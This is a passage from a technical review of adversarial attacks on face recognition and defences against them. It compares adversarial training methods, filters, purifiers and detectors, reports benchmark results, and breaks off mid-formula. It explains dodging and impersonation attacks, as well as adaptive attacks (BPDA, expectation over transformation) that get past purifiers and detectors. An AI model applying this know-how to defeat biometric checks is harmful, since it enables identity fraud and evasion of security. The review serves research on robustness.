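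Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. In Yang and colleagues' version, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run nine steps of PGD, each moving every pixel value one level in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed photographs and adjust the weights to reduce it, treating the perturbations as constants.
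4. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

Without the fresh start in step 4, the network could learn to ignore one fixed set of perturbations and remain open to others.

A score that is a weighted sum of pixel values illustrates why adversarial training works and why it can reduce accuracy. Suppose a pixel is usually $\mu$ levels brighter than average in photographs of one person and $\mu$ levels darker in photographs of another. With a weight of $w$, it adds $w\mu$ to the score for the right person, and an attacker who can change it by up to $\varepsilon$ levels can subtract $w\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, the pixel contributes $3w$ on an unaltered photograph and $-5w$ on an attacked one, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. But the pixel does help distinguish the two people, and a model that ignores thousands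 of such faint differences will sometimes confuse faces that an ordinary model can tell apart.

The attack used in training also differs somewhat from the one the system will face. The training attack is designed to make the network misidentify someone in the training set, whereas a real attacker changes the distance between two embeddings, usually of people the network has never seen. Both attacks move an embedding, so protection against one should help against the other, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

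PGD training, in this form, uses only perturbed photographs. TRADES, a method from 2019, keeps the unaltered ones and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the answer:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\omega(x_i),y_i,W\big)+\beta\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\eta_i)\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the people in the training set, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. A network might give the right person 90% on the original photograph and one other person the remaining 10%. The penalty is then about 0.01 if a perturbation lowers the 90% to 85%, and 0.37 if it lowers it to 50%. The developer sets β, and a larger value makes the network more robust but less accurate on unperturbed photographs.

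### Losses built for embeddings

The easiest way to adapt PGD training to faces is to replace $L$ with one of the margin losses that face models already use. SphereFace multiplies the angle to the correct person's direction by a constant, ArcFace adds a constant to the angle, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the angle's cosine. Yang and colleagues tried all three.

FaceNet's triplet loss needs more thought, because it compares three photographs at once. The anchor $a$ and the positive $p$ show the same person, and the negative $n$ shows somebody else. For embeddings of length one, and a margin $m$, the loss is

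$$\max\big(0,\ m+\|a-p\|^2-\|a-n\|^2\big)=\max\big(0,\ m+2\,a\cdot(n-p)\big).$$

In deep metric learning, the loss for one photograph depends on which others are in the batch, and so does the worst perturbation. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) considered perturbing every training image simultaneously but rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. They also proposed a penalty on how far a perturbation can move an image's embedding. For triplets, they perturbed only one of the three images to save computation.

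The network learns to resist different attacks depending on which image is perturbed. Perturbing the positive pushes it away from the anchor, which is dodging, and perturbing the negative pulls it towards the anchor, which is impersonation. Perturbing the anchor does both, since the right-hand side of the formula grows as $a$ moves away from $p$ and towards $n$. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) perturbs the anchor for a similar reason, as the anchor appears in both distances and so gives more useful gradients.

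Panum and colleagues tested their adversarial training on images of birds, cars and products, measuring accuracy as how often the nearest reference image belonged to the right class. PGD attacks cut the accuracy of ordinary models from at least 59.1% to 4.0% or less. On the product photographs, adversarial training gave 53.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 71.8% for the best ordinary model when it was not attacked. The attack budget was 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this was a much easier test than a budget of 8 levels.

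The choice of negative also affects robustness. With a margin of 0.2 and a squared distance of 0.6 between anchor and positive, a negative at 1.9 gives a loss of zero, so the triplet provides no gradient for the network to learn from or an attacker to follow. A negative at 0.7 gives a loss of 0.1 and a usable gradient. Such a lookalike is called a hard negative. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) found that networks were more robust when trained with negatives only slightly further from the anchor than the positive, rather than with more distant ones, because attacks on these close triplets succeed more often and force the network to separate the negative from the anchor.

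Negatives can also be too hard. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou et al., 2020) reports that most earlier researchers had concluded that the hardest negatives make training fail, but that a simple change to the loss can fix this. A common compromise is to use the closest negative in the current batch. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen et al., 2026), a defence against changes in features such as age and pose, does this after perturbing the anchor, since the perturbation may change which stranger is closest. A training set with few people will contain few close lookalikes, so this part of the method probably works less well when data are limited.

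Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, avoid the search by making their own hard negatives. They pair a source photograph $x_s$ with a target photograph $x_t$ of someone else, and perturb the source until its embedding is as close as possible to the target's. Then they add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\Big(0,\ m+\|f(x_s+\eta)-f(x_s)\|^2-\|f(x_s+\eta)-f(x_t)\|^2\Big).$$

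The perturbed source photograph is the anchor, the original photograph is the positive, and the target is the negative. The penalty is zero only when the perturbed photograph is closer to its original than to the target by at least the margin. Before each pass through the data, Zhong and Deng randomly assign half the people to be sources and half to be targets. Because the attack compares embeddings directly, it resembles the impersonation that a real system would face.

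### The defended models in RobFR

Yang and colleagues trained six defended models on CASIA-WebFace with a perturbation budget of 8 levels and tested them on LFW. The table compares these models with Softmax-IR, an undefended model from the same study. The ℓ∞ columns use BIM, an iterative attack. The ℓ2 columns use Carlini and Wagner's attack and give the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, dodging | ℓ∞, impersonation | ℓ2, dodging | ℓ2, impersonation |
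|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-IR, undefended | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| PGD, SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| PGD, AM loss | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |

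*Median smallest successful perturbation, in brightness levels out of 255.*

Under the ℓ∞ norm, dodging the PGD-trained model took a change about six times as large as dodging Softmax-IR. The median change needed to dodge the PGD-trained model was above its training budget of 8, so the kind of attack it had trained on failed for most pairs. The PGD-trained model also behaves more like a linear one, since a single-step attack needed a change only 25% larger than BIM did to dodge it, compared with 42% larger for Softmax-IR.

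Against ℓ2 attacks the gain was much smaller, from 0.78 to 2.06 levels, or about 2.6 times. Training covered changes of up to 8 levels at every pixel value, but an ℓ2 attacker can make larger changes to the values with the most influence. For example, changing one value in 64 by 16.5 levels gives a root-mean-square change of 2.06, and training included no changes that large. TRADES did somewhat better than PGD training against these attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy.

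The margin losses reduced accuracy more without making dodging harder, but the SphereFace and ArcFace versions resisted impersonation better under the ℓ∞ norm. Small differences between these models mean little, though, because the AM and CosFace versions differ by 1.2 percentage points in clean accuracy even though their losses have the same formula.

On LFW's 6,000 test pairs, the fall in accuracy from 99.6% to 91.3% raises the number of mistakes from about 24 to about 522. At the stricter threshold a bank would need, the model would also reject more genuine matches than it did in this test.

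### Was it the method or the data?

The undefended and defended models in this comparison learned from different data. Yang and colleagues trained their own undefended models on MS-Celeb-1M, whose cleaned version, MS1MV2, has nearly twelve times as many images as CASIA-WebFace and eight times as many people. They identify the defended models only by method, so the network designs may also differ.

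Zhong and Deng trained defended and undefended models on the same data, which helps separate the two effects. They started from already trained ArcFace models and retrained them for at most three passes through the data, either with added adversarial images or with their triplet penalty. They then tried to impersonate five target people using all 13,233 LFW photographs, with a match threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand.

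| Training set | Defence | LFW accuracy | YouTube Faces accuracy | Attack success, ε = 5 | Attack success, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | None | 99.5% | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Adversarial images | 99.4% | 94.7% | 5.7% | 49.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Triplet penalty | 99.5% | 94.8% | 3.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | None | 99.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| VGGFace2 | Adversarial images | 99.5% | 97.2% | 5.5% | 63.8% |
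| VGGFace2 | Triplet penalty | 99.6% | 97.5% | 6.1% | 35.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | None | 99.7% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | Adversarial images | 99.6% | 96.2% | 20.1% | 62.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | Triplet penalty | 99.8% | 96.9% | 7.9% | 61.4% |

Without a defence, the model trained on CASIA-WebFace scored only 0.2 points lower on LFW than the one trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so the smaller dataset alone can't explain a loss of 8 to 15 points in *RobFR*. A different network design probably can't either, since all fifteen undefended models scored at least 98.2%. Most of the loss probably comes from adversarial training, either alone or combined with limited data. Running Yang and colleagues' PGD training on MS-Celeb-1M would distinguish between these two explanations, but none of these papers did so.

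Zhong and Deng's own defences barely reduced accuracy on LFW. The drop was larger on YouTube Faces, a harder test built from video, where training on adversarial images lowered the CASIA-WebFace model's accuracy by 0.9 points. Scores on LFW are so close to 100% that such a loss may not show up there.

The robustness figures look similar to those in *RobFR*, with about half of the attacks at a budget of 10 levels failing, but Zhong and Deng's test was probably easier to pass. Their threshold admitted very few false matches, which makes impersonation harder, they did not test dodging in this experiment, and their attack took only about twelve steps of one level each. Their results show that some protection against impersonation is possible with little loss of accuracy, but not that the protection in *RobFR* could be achieved with a loss of only a tenth of a point.

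Training on more data didn't make the defended models safer. At a perturbation budget of 10, 27.4% of attacks succeeded against the model trained with the triplet penalty on CASIA-WebFace, compared with 61.4% when it was trained on the far larger MS-Celeb-1M. Retraining the MS-Celeb-1M model on VGGFace2, which has many images of relatively few people, lowered the attack success rate to 19.5%. Zhong and Deng therefore recommend datasets like VGGFace2, but they also used a different margin for each dataset, so the number of people may not explain the difference.

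*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) made a simpler comparison between two FaceNet models trained on CASIA-WebFace, one normally and one with single-step FGSM perturbations of up to 8 levels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on LFW from 99.13% to 98.27%. This doubled the error rate, but the drop in accuracy was a tenth of that in *RobFR*.

The smaller loss of accuracy may reflect weaker protection. Deb and colleagues used the experiment to show how much accuracy fell and did not report how well the adversarially trained model withstood attacks. In Zhong and Deng's tests on handwritten digits, a network trained on single-step perturbations classified 99.9% of digits correctly under a single-step attack but only 3.1% under BIM, which takes many steps. Those tests used digits rather than faces and a perturbation budget of about 77 levels, but we can learn little about a defence from a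 small loss of accuracy until someone has attacked it with many steps.

### Computing costs

Adversarial training is slow because every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. With nine attack steps plus the weight update, it needs about ten passes where ordinary training needs one. By that count, one adversarial epoch on CASIA-WebFace takes about as much computation as an ordinary epoch on five million photographs, nearly the whole of MS1MV2. Yang and colleagues mention that adversarial training is computationally demanding but give no figures.

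*Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) gives training times for a related task, matching photographs of pedestrians from different cameras. A pass through the Market-1501 dataset took 20.7 seconds with ordinary training and 328.5 seconds with adversarial training on embeddings, about 16 times as long. The paper's own defence took 545.5 seconds. Adversarial training on embeddings was less effective with larger batches, which would use the hardware more efficiently. Raising the batch size from 32 to 256 images lowered the share of correct top matches from 87.7% to 81.3% on clean images and from 55.9% to 44.6% under one of the attacks.

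Zhong and Deng started from a trained model, which reduces the number of training passes but not the computation each pass takes. Shapira and colleagues also started from trained models and used only a few attack steps per image, but training each model still took four days on eight graphics processors, with about 52,000 pairs of photographs.

### The accuracy cost in recent work

Recent results for image classification still show a clear trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, robust models had clean accuracies between 50% and 84% with a budget of 4 levels, while the ordinary reference model reached 93.6%. The gap remained substantial between robust and ordinary models with the same architecture.

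Place recognition is closer to face recognition, because it also compares embeddings and has to work for places absent from training. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares plain adversarial training with a variant called ARAFT on two pretrained models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed queries whose top result shows the right place. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had lowered it by 9.5 points for SuperVLAD and 6.9 for BoQ, while ARAFT had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points, respectively.

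ARAFT reached a robust score of 47.3% on SuperVLAD and 55.3% on BoQ with a loss of under 5 points. No version of plain adversarial training had so small a loss. It overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ, and its robust score peaked at 56.1% and 58.3%. These losses are about as large as those in *RobFR*, even though both methods started from a trained model, so starting from one is not enough to keep the loss small.

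For faces, Shapira and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. On LFW, accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.5% for both of the models they defended. On VGG-Face, one model stayed at 100% and the other fell from 100% to 99.4%. The tests had only 216 and 156 same-person pairs respectively, so each of these changes amounts to a single pair. Like Zhong and Deng, they keep unaltered photographs in the training loss, which probably helps preserve accuracy.

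### When the defender moves last

Adversarial perturbations can also protect people from face recognition. Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs before their owners post them online. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. A company that enrols the altered photographs should then fail to recognise the same person in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera. Here the recognition company is the defender, and it can choose its training method after seeing the attack.

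Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They used a network trained on CASIA-WebFace and identified each new photograph by finding the nearest stored embedding. The error rate was 8% for unprotected people and between 55% and 77% for people who had altered all their online photographs.

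They then ran the public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and retrained the network to name these people from both altered and unaltered versions. The retrained network recognised people who had used Fawkes or LowKey as reliably as everyone else. The retraining also worked for another set of celebrities, so the network had not just memorised the faces it was retrained on.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that training a model to resist perturbations in published photographs is easier than adversarial training proper. Those perturbations are fixed and don't change when the model's weights do, so there is no inner maximum to solve. A company may not even need to retrain. The 2021 version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a newer face model, and LowKey failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. CLIP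 is still vulnerable to perturbations computed against it, but these can't protect photographs that a company has already collected.

The company can also avoid most of the loss of accuracy by keeping two models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used a robust model only when MagFace found no confident match, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on unaltered photographs, and it still recognised people who had altered theirs.

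At a phone lock or a border gate, the operator has to install a model before the attacker chooses a perturbation. An attacker who obtains a copy of the model can compute a new perturbation against both networks and the rule for switching between them.

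## Can filtering or screening images do the job instead?

Adversarial training changes the recognition network, which takes a lot of computing and often lowers accuracy. Many researchers instead add a step before the network. Filters destroy the fine patterns that carry a perturbation, purifiers try to rebuild the original face, and detectors reject suspicious images. An operator can add any of these to a recognition system without retraining it.

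### Simple filters

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block roughly, so part of the perturbation disappears. Blurring replaces each pixel value with the average of its neighbourhood. If an attacker adds 8 levels to five of nine neighbouring values and subtracts 8 from the other four, the average moves by only 0.9 levels. Random resizing and padding changes the face's size slightly and places it at a random position in a blank frame, which misaligns the perturbation much as an unfamiliar face detector does.

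Bit-depth reduction rounds each brightness value to a coarser scale. If values are rounded to multiples of 16, 117 becomes 112, and raising it by 2 has no effect. But raising 119 by 2 gives 121, which rounds to 128 instead of 112, so the network receives a change of 16. If brightness values are evenly spread, a perturbation of 2 crosses a rounding boundary one time in eight and becomes a change of 16, so the average change is still 2.

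Yang and colleagues tested three of these filters with ordinary face models. The table compares the filters with the fifteen undefended models and with PGD training.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, dodging | ℓ∞, impersonation | ℓ2, dodging | ℓ2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (range of 15 models) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 | 0.39–0.71 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
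| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |

*Median smallest successful perturbation, in brightness levels out of 255. The ℓ∞ columns use BIM and the ℓ2 columns use Carlini and Wagner's attack.*

The filters barely reduced accuracy, but none gave half the ℓ∞ robustness of PGD training. Under the ℓ2 norm, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did little or nothing, but random resizing and padding came close to PGD training and had clean accuracy 8 points higher.

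These figures may overstate how well the filters work, because a better attack could find smaller perturbations. Without a filter, BIM beat the momentum method on every model in the benchmark. With JPEG compression and random resizing, the momentum method did better, dodging the randomised system with a change of 4.25 levels. The momentum method combines gradients from many steps, which helps when each one is unreliable, so the filters were probably disrupting the attacker's search as well as removing the perturbation.

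### Rebuilding the face

*Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that recognition models cope fairly well with random noise. Adding the same amount of noise to different regions of a face changed ArcFace's similarity score much more for some regions than for others. The defence therefore searches for an "immune space", a limited set of image patterns within which a perturbation does little harm, and forces each incoming photograph into it.

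The patterns come from principal component analysis of 5,000 face photographs. This standard technique describes each photograph as the average face plus a weighted sum of patterns of light and dark. For each new photograph, a neural network chooses which of the 2,500 most important patterns to keep. If the columns of a matrix $B$ hold the chosen patterns and $m$ is the average face, the rebuilt image is

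$$x' = BB^{\top}(x-m)+m,$$

and anything outside the chosen patterns disappears. Ren and colleagues trained the network to rebuild faces accurately from as few patterns as possible. They used photographs with random noise and no adversarial images, so the defence can't overfit to one kind of attack.

A greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels has 12,544 values, so filtering keeps at most a fifth of the possible directions. This would shrink random noise to less than half its original size, but an attacker who knows the patterns can build the whole perturbation from them.

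Ren and colleagues measured this difference on LFW. They attacked both same-person and different-person pairs with a perturbation 4% as large as the image.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, attacker unaware of defence | PGD, attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| MagNet, a learned purifier | 1.5% | 46.1% | 98.7% |
| Zhong and Deng's triplet penalty | 2.6% | 61.1% | 98.1% |
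| HGD, a learned noise remover | 1.1% | 49.7% | 89.6% |
| Noise removal inside the network | 0.9% | 31.3% | 87.7% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 2.0% | 29.8% | 63.3% |

*Equal error rate on LFW.*

Guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%. A higher rate means the attack has made photographs of different people look more alike than photographs of the same person. Perturbation inactivation did best, but its error rate reached 63.3% when the attacker knew about it, and 88.4% when the attacker took 100 steps. It did much better against a patterned sticker on the forehead. With an informed attacker, the sticker raised its error rate to 7.2%, compared with 34.9% for the next best defence.

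How well the defence works also depends on which photographs supply the patterns. In the main test, the patterns came from LFW, the same collection as the test pairs, but from different images. Ren and colleagues also tested the defence on MegaFace, another collection. The equal error rate on unaltered photographs there was 1.3% with no defence, 3.8% with patterns from MegaFace and 10.4% with patterns from LFW. On a collection that includes faces in profile, the LFW patterns raised the rate from 3.3% to 20.3%. Five thousand photographs may be enough to rebuild similar photographs but not faces in unfamiliar poses.

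Diffusion purification uses a much richer model of what images look like. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffPure the canonical defence of this kind. DiffPure adds random noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise in small steps with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases details that distinguish one person from another.

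In *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on InsightFace, a widely used recognition model. With a budget of about 8 levels, ordinary PGD impersonation succeeded every time without a defence and 0.4% of the time with DiffPure. The single-step FGSM attack still succeeded 32.8% of the time with DiffPure. The share of genuine users rejected also rose from 0.3% to 5.0%, partly because the defended system used a stricter threshold.

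### Screening out suspicious images

A detector is usually a small network that classifies images as genuine or altered. It can easily learn to detect one attack but miss another. Deb and colleagues trained several earlier detectors on three gradient-based attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). They tested the detectors on LFW, using equal numbers of real and altered photographs, so guessing would be right half the time. A simple two-class network was right 92% to 95% of the time on the familiar attacks. Its accuracy fell to 69% on AdvFaces, which uses a neural network to generate the perturbation, and to 50% on attacks that warp the face or edit its attributes. Two detectors that used a recognition model's internal features were right 75% to 95% of the time on familiar attacks and 50% to 62% on new ones.

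FaceGuard, the defence that Deb and colleagues built, generates its own training attacks. It has three main networks that learn together:

1. A generator takes a real face and a list of 128 random numbers, and produces a perturbation. Its training favours small, realistic changes that stop FaceNet from matching the face to the original. It must also produce different perturbations for different random numbers.
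2. A detector learns to distinguish these altered faces from real ones.
3. A purifier estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. Its training favours results that FaceNet matches to the original and the detector accepts as real.

When the generator and detector are trained together, the generator keeps changing, so the detector has no fixed set of examples to memorise. When Deb and colleagues instead trained a detector on the output of a finished generator, it was right only 52% of the time on AdvFaces. Training the two together raised this to 99.8%.

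FaceGuard was trained on CASIA-WebFace and tested with six attacks absent from its training. The detector misclassified only 28 of 9,164 real photographs and 46 of 54,984 altered ones. All but two of the altered photographs it missed were warped faces. False alarms would still matter at a busy gate. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would flag about 31 genuine photographs for each attack it caught.

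FaceGuard makes false alarms less harmful by sending flagged images to the purifier instead of rejecting them. At a threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand, the attacks cut the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace matched from 99.8% to 34.3%. FaceGuard raised it to 77.5% and left results on unaltered photographs almost unchanged. The detector caught nearly every attack, so most of the remaining failures must come from the purifier. Rejecting flagged images would catch more attackers at a border gate, where an officer can take over, but at a surveillance camera it would still leave the dodger unidentified.

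The six attacks were new to FaceGuard, but Deb and colleagues designed them to fool ArcFace, not the detector or purifier. An adaptive attacker could include both in the calculation. Let $P$ be the purifier and $s(x)$ the detector's suspicion score. A dodger could then look for the image within the budget that maximises

$$D(P(x),x^r)-\lambda s(x),$$

where $D$ is the distance between embeddings and $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. Results against attacks that ignore the detector say little about this one.

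### Hidden gradients and randomness

A filter can defeat a gradient attack without making the system robust. Rounding pixel values is the simplest example. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the filter is zero almost everywhere. The attacker then can't use the gradient to work out how to change the image, even though a small perturbation may still fool the system.

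One solution is to run the real filter forwards and use a simpler function when computing the gradient. A light filter $g$ leaves most of the image intact, so the attacker can assume that $g(x)\approx x$ and use

$$\nabla_x D(g(x),x^r)\approx \nabla_z D(z,x^r)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The approximation doesn't have to be exact, because each step of the attack only has to move in a useful direction, and later steps can correct the errors.

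Random filters need another remedy. A perturbation tuned to one random crop may fail on the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over $K$ random draws $\omega_k$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x D\big(g(x;\omega_k),x^r\big).$$

The random part of an average over $K$ draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 25 draws reduce it to a fifth. This averaging method is called expectation over transformation, and it produces perturbations that work for most draws.

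Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that attackers could get around defences based on hidden or randomised gradients, and proposed signs for recognising such defences. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tailored attacks to another group of published defences. They concluded that a fixed list of standard attacks is not enough to test a defence, because each defence needs an attack designed around it.

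Ren and colleagues applied the 2018 checks to perturbation inactivation. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and larger perturbations succeeded more often, as expected when gradients are informative. Replacing the random choice of patterns with a fixed rule when computing gradients raised the equal error rate only from 63.3% to 68.2%, so hidden gradients don't explain most of the protection. The attack reached 88.4% after 100 steps, which suggests that harmful perturbations still exist inside the immune space but take longer to find.

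### Diffusion purifiers under adaptive attack

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test. Their many denoising steps make the exact gradient hard to compute, and the purifiers change even a clean image too much for the approximation $g(x)\approx x$ to work well. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), computing the exact gradient often took an impractical amount of memory, so for most defences, researchers treated BPDA as the strongest available test.

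Better attacks have sharply lowered the results. DiffPure reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 16.8% for diffusion models when the tester controls the randomness. A real attacker would not know the random noise in advance, so this estimate is pessimistic. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure with an attack that makes smooth, gradual changes, which noise removers tend to fail to remove, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0%. The paper's own purifier held up substantially better.

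Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight filters and purifiers on everyday photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4 levels and the same undefended classifier behind each. They computed the adaptive attack through their own small diffusion purifier, with only three denoising steps and averaging over five random draws, and did not use the gradients of the defence they were attacking.

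| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success of ordinary PGD | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blur | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 89.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 95.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

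On average, the success rate rose from 16% to 79%. The classifier got 13% of blurred images wrong even without an attack, so the attacker did not cause some of the failures in the middle column. An attack based on BPDA and averaging succeeded 78% of the time against mean blur but only 16% against DiffPure, so testing with that attack alone would have made DiffPure look fairly safe.

Wang, Sun and colleagues found an even larger gap for faces. DiffPure stopped nearly all ordinary PGD attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. Their own defence replaces small, randomly chosen windows of the image with their average brightness, then uses a diffusion model to restore the face. This lowered the success rate to 77.4%, which is still far too high for unlocking phones or verifying bank customers.

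These tests take so much computing that it is easy to stop too soon. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one successful attack on a diffusion purifier could process only 16 images a day on each high-end graphics processor, and the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers for AI agents that read screenshots of web pages. Continuing a defence-aware attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points, though this was tested on only 20 pages.

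### When the attacker cannot adapt

Supporters of filters can reply that many attackers won't go to this trouble. Someone may reuse a public tool, or submit photographs altered before the operator installed the filter. Ren and colleagues tested this case with TALFW, a version of LFW containing ready-made perturbations that fool commercial recognition services. At the equal-error threshold, Amazon's service was right 68.1% of the time on these photographs, and 94.2% of the time when perturbation inactivation cleaned them first. Microsoft's service improved from 68.3% to 90.0%. The defence needed no extra training and no access to either model.

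The random window filter designed by Wang, Sun and colleagues blurs images and needs no training data. In four transfer attacks with a budget of 4 levels, impersonation succeeded between 91.5% and 95.0% of the time without a defence. The filter alone cut this to between 1.2% and 6.3%, while DiffPure left it at between 29.7% and 41.7%. The blur also made recognition less reliable for genuine users, 6.4% of whom were rejected.

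Diffusion purifiers are slower than simple filters, which need little enough computation to run on a phone. According to *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), the computation diffusion purifiers need grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, which limits their practical use.

An attacker may be able to adapt to a filter even if it is kept secret. The adaptive attack by Wang, Zheng and colleagues took 2.3 minutes per image and required no queries to the target's purifier, although it used the same classifier as the target. An attacker who only suspects that a system purifies its images can prepare for purifiers in general.

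## Why does robustness need more training data than accuracy?

Attackers who plan for a filter can usually get past it, so much of the protection has to come from the recognition network itself, which must learn it from photographs. Half a million photographs are enough to train a network that scores above 99% on LFW, but a collection large enough for accuracy may still be too small for robustness.

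### Three kinds of shortage

"Limited training data" can mean few people, few photographs of each person, or few kinds of attack. Each shortage should weaken a face recogniser in a different way.

When the training set contains few people, the network can tell them apart using a few coarse features. People outside the training set who share those features will have similar embeddings. Large parts of the embedding sphere will contain no training faces, and a traveller whose embedding lands there gets only the protection that happens to carry over from the training faces. Impersonation attacks should benefit most from a small training set, because it contains few close lookalikes.

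With few photographs of each person, the network learns little about how a face changes with pose, lighting and age. Its embeddings of one person's photographs then lie further apart, with some pairs already near the match threshold, so an attacker trying to avoid recognition doesn't have to move an embedding as far to cross it. Some training methods don't work at all with so few photographs. Triplet loss, for example, needs two photographs of the same person, and most people in LFW have only one.

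If a defence is trained on only a few kinds of attack, more photographs may not help it resist others, because every training perturbation stays within the same perturbation budget. Patterned spectacle frames, for example, fall outside that budget.

Face datasets usually differ in both the number of people and the number of photographs per person. CASIA-WebFace has about 47 photographs per person, while MS1MV2 has about 68 and also covers far more people. If a defence works better when trained on one than on the other, the comparison can't show which of these differences is responsible.

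### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more examples than accuracy even in a very simple setting. There are two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each image is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a fixed pattern unknown to the learner. Its length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size about 1. The noise $z$ is drawn separately for each entry from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The theorem allows $\sigma$ to be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in a large image the noise can be much larger than the pattern at any single entry.

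Accuracy needs only one training example. The learner multiplies the image $x$ by its label $y$ to get a list of weights, $w=yx$, and classifies a new image $x'$ by the sign of $w\cdot x'$. With high probability, this rule is wrong at most 1% of the time.

For robustness, the learner can average the weights from $n$ examples. If an attacker can change every entry by up to ε, for ε between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, the error under attack is at most 1% once

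$$n\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

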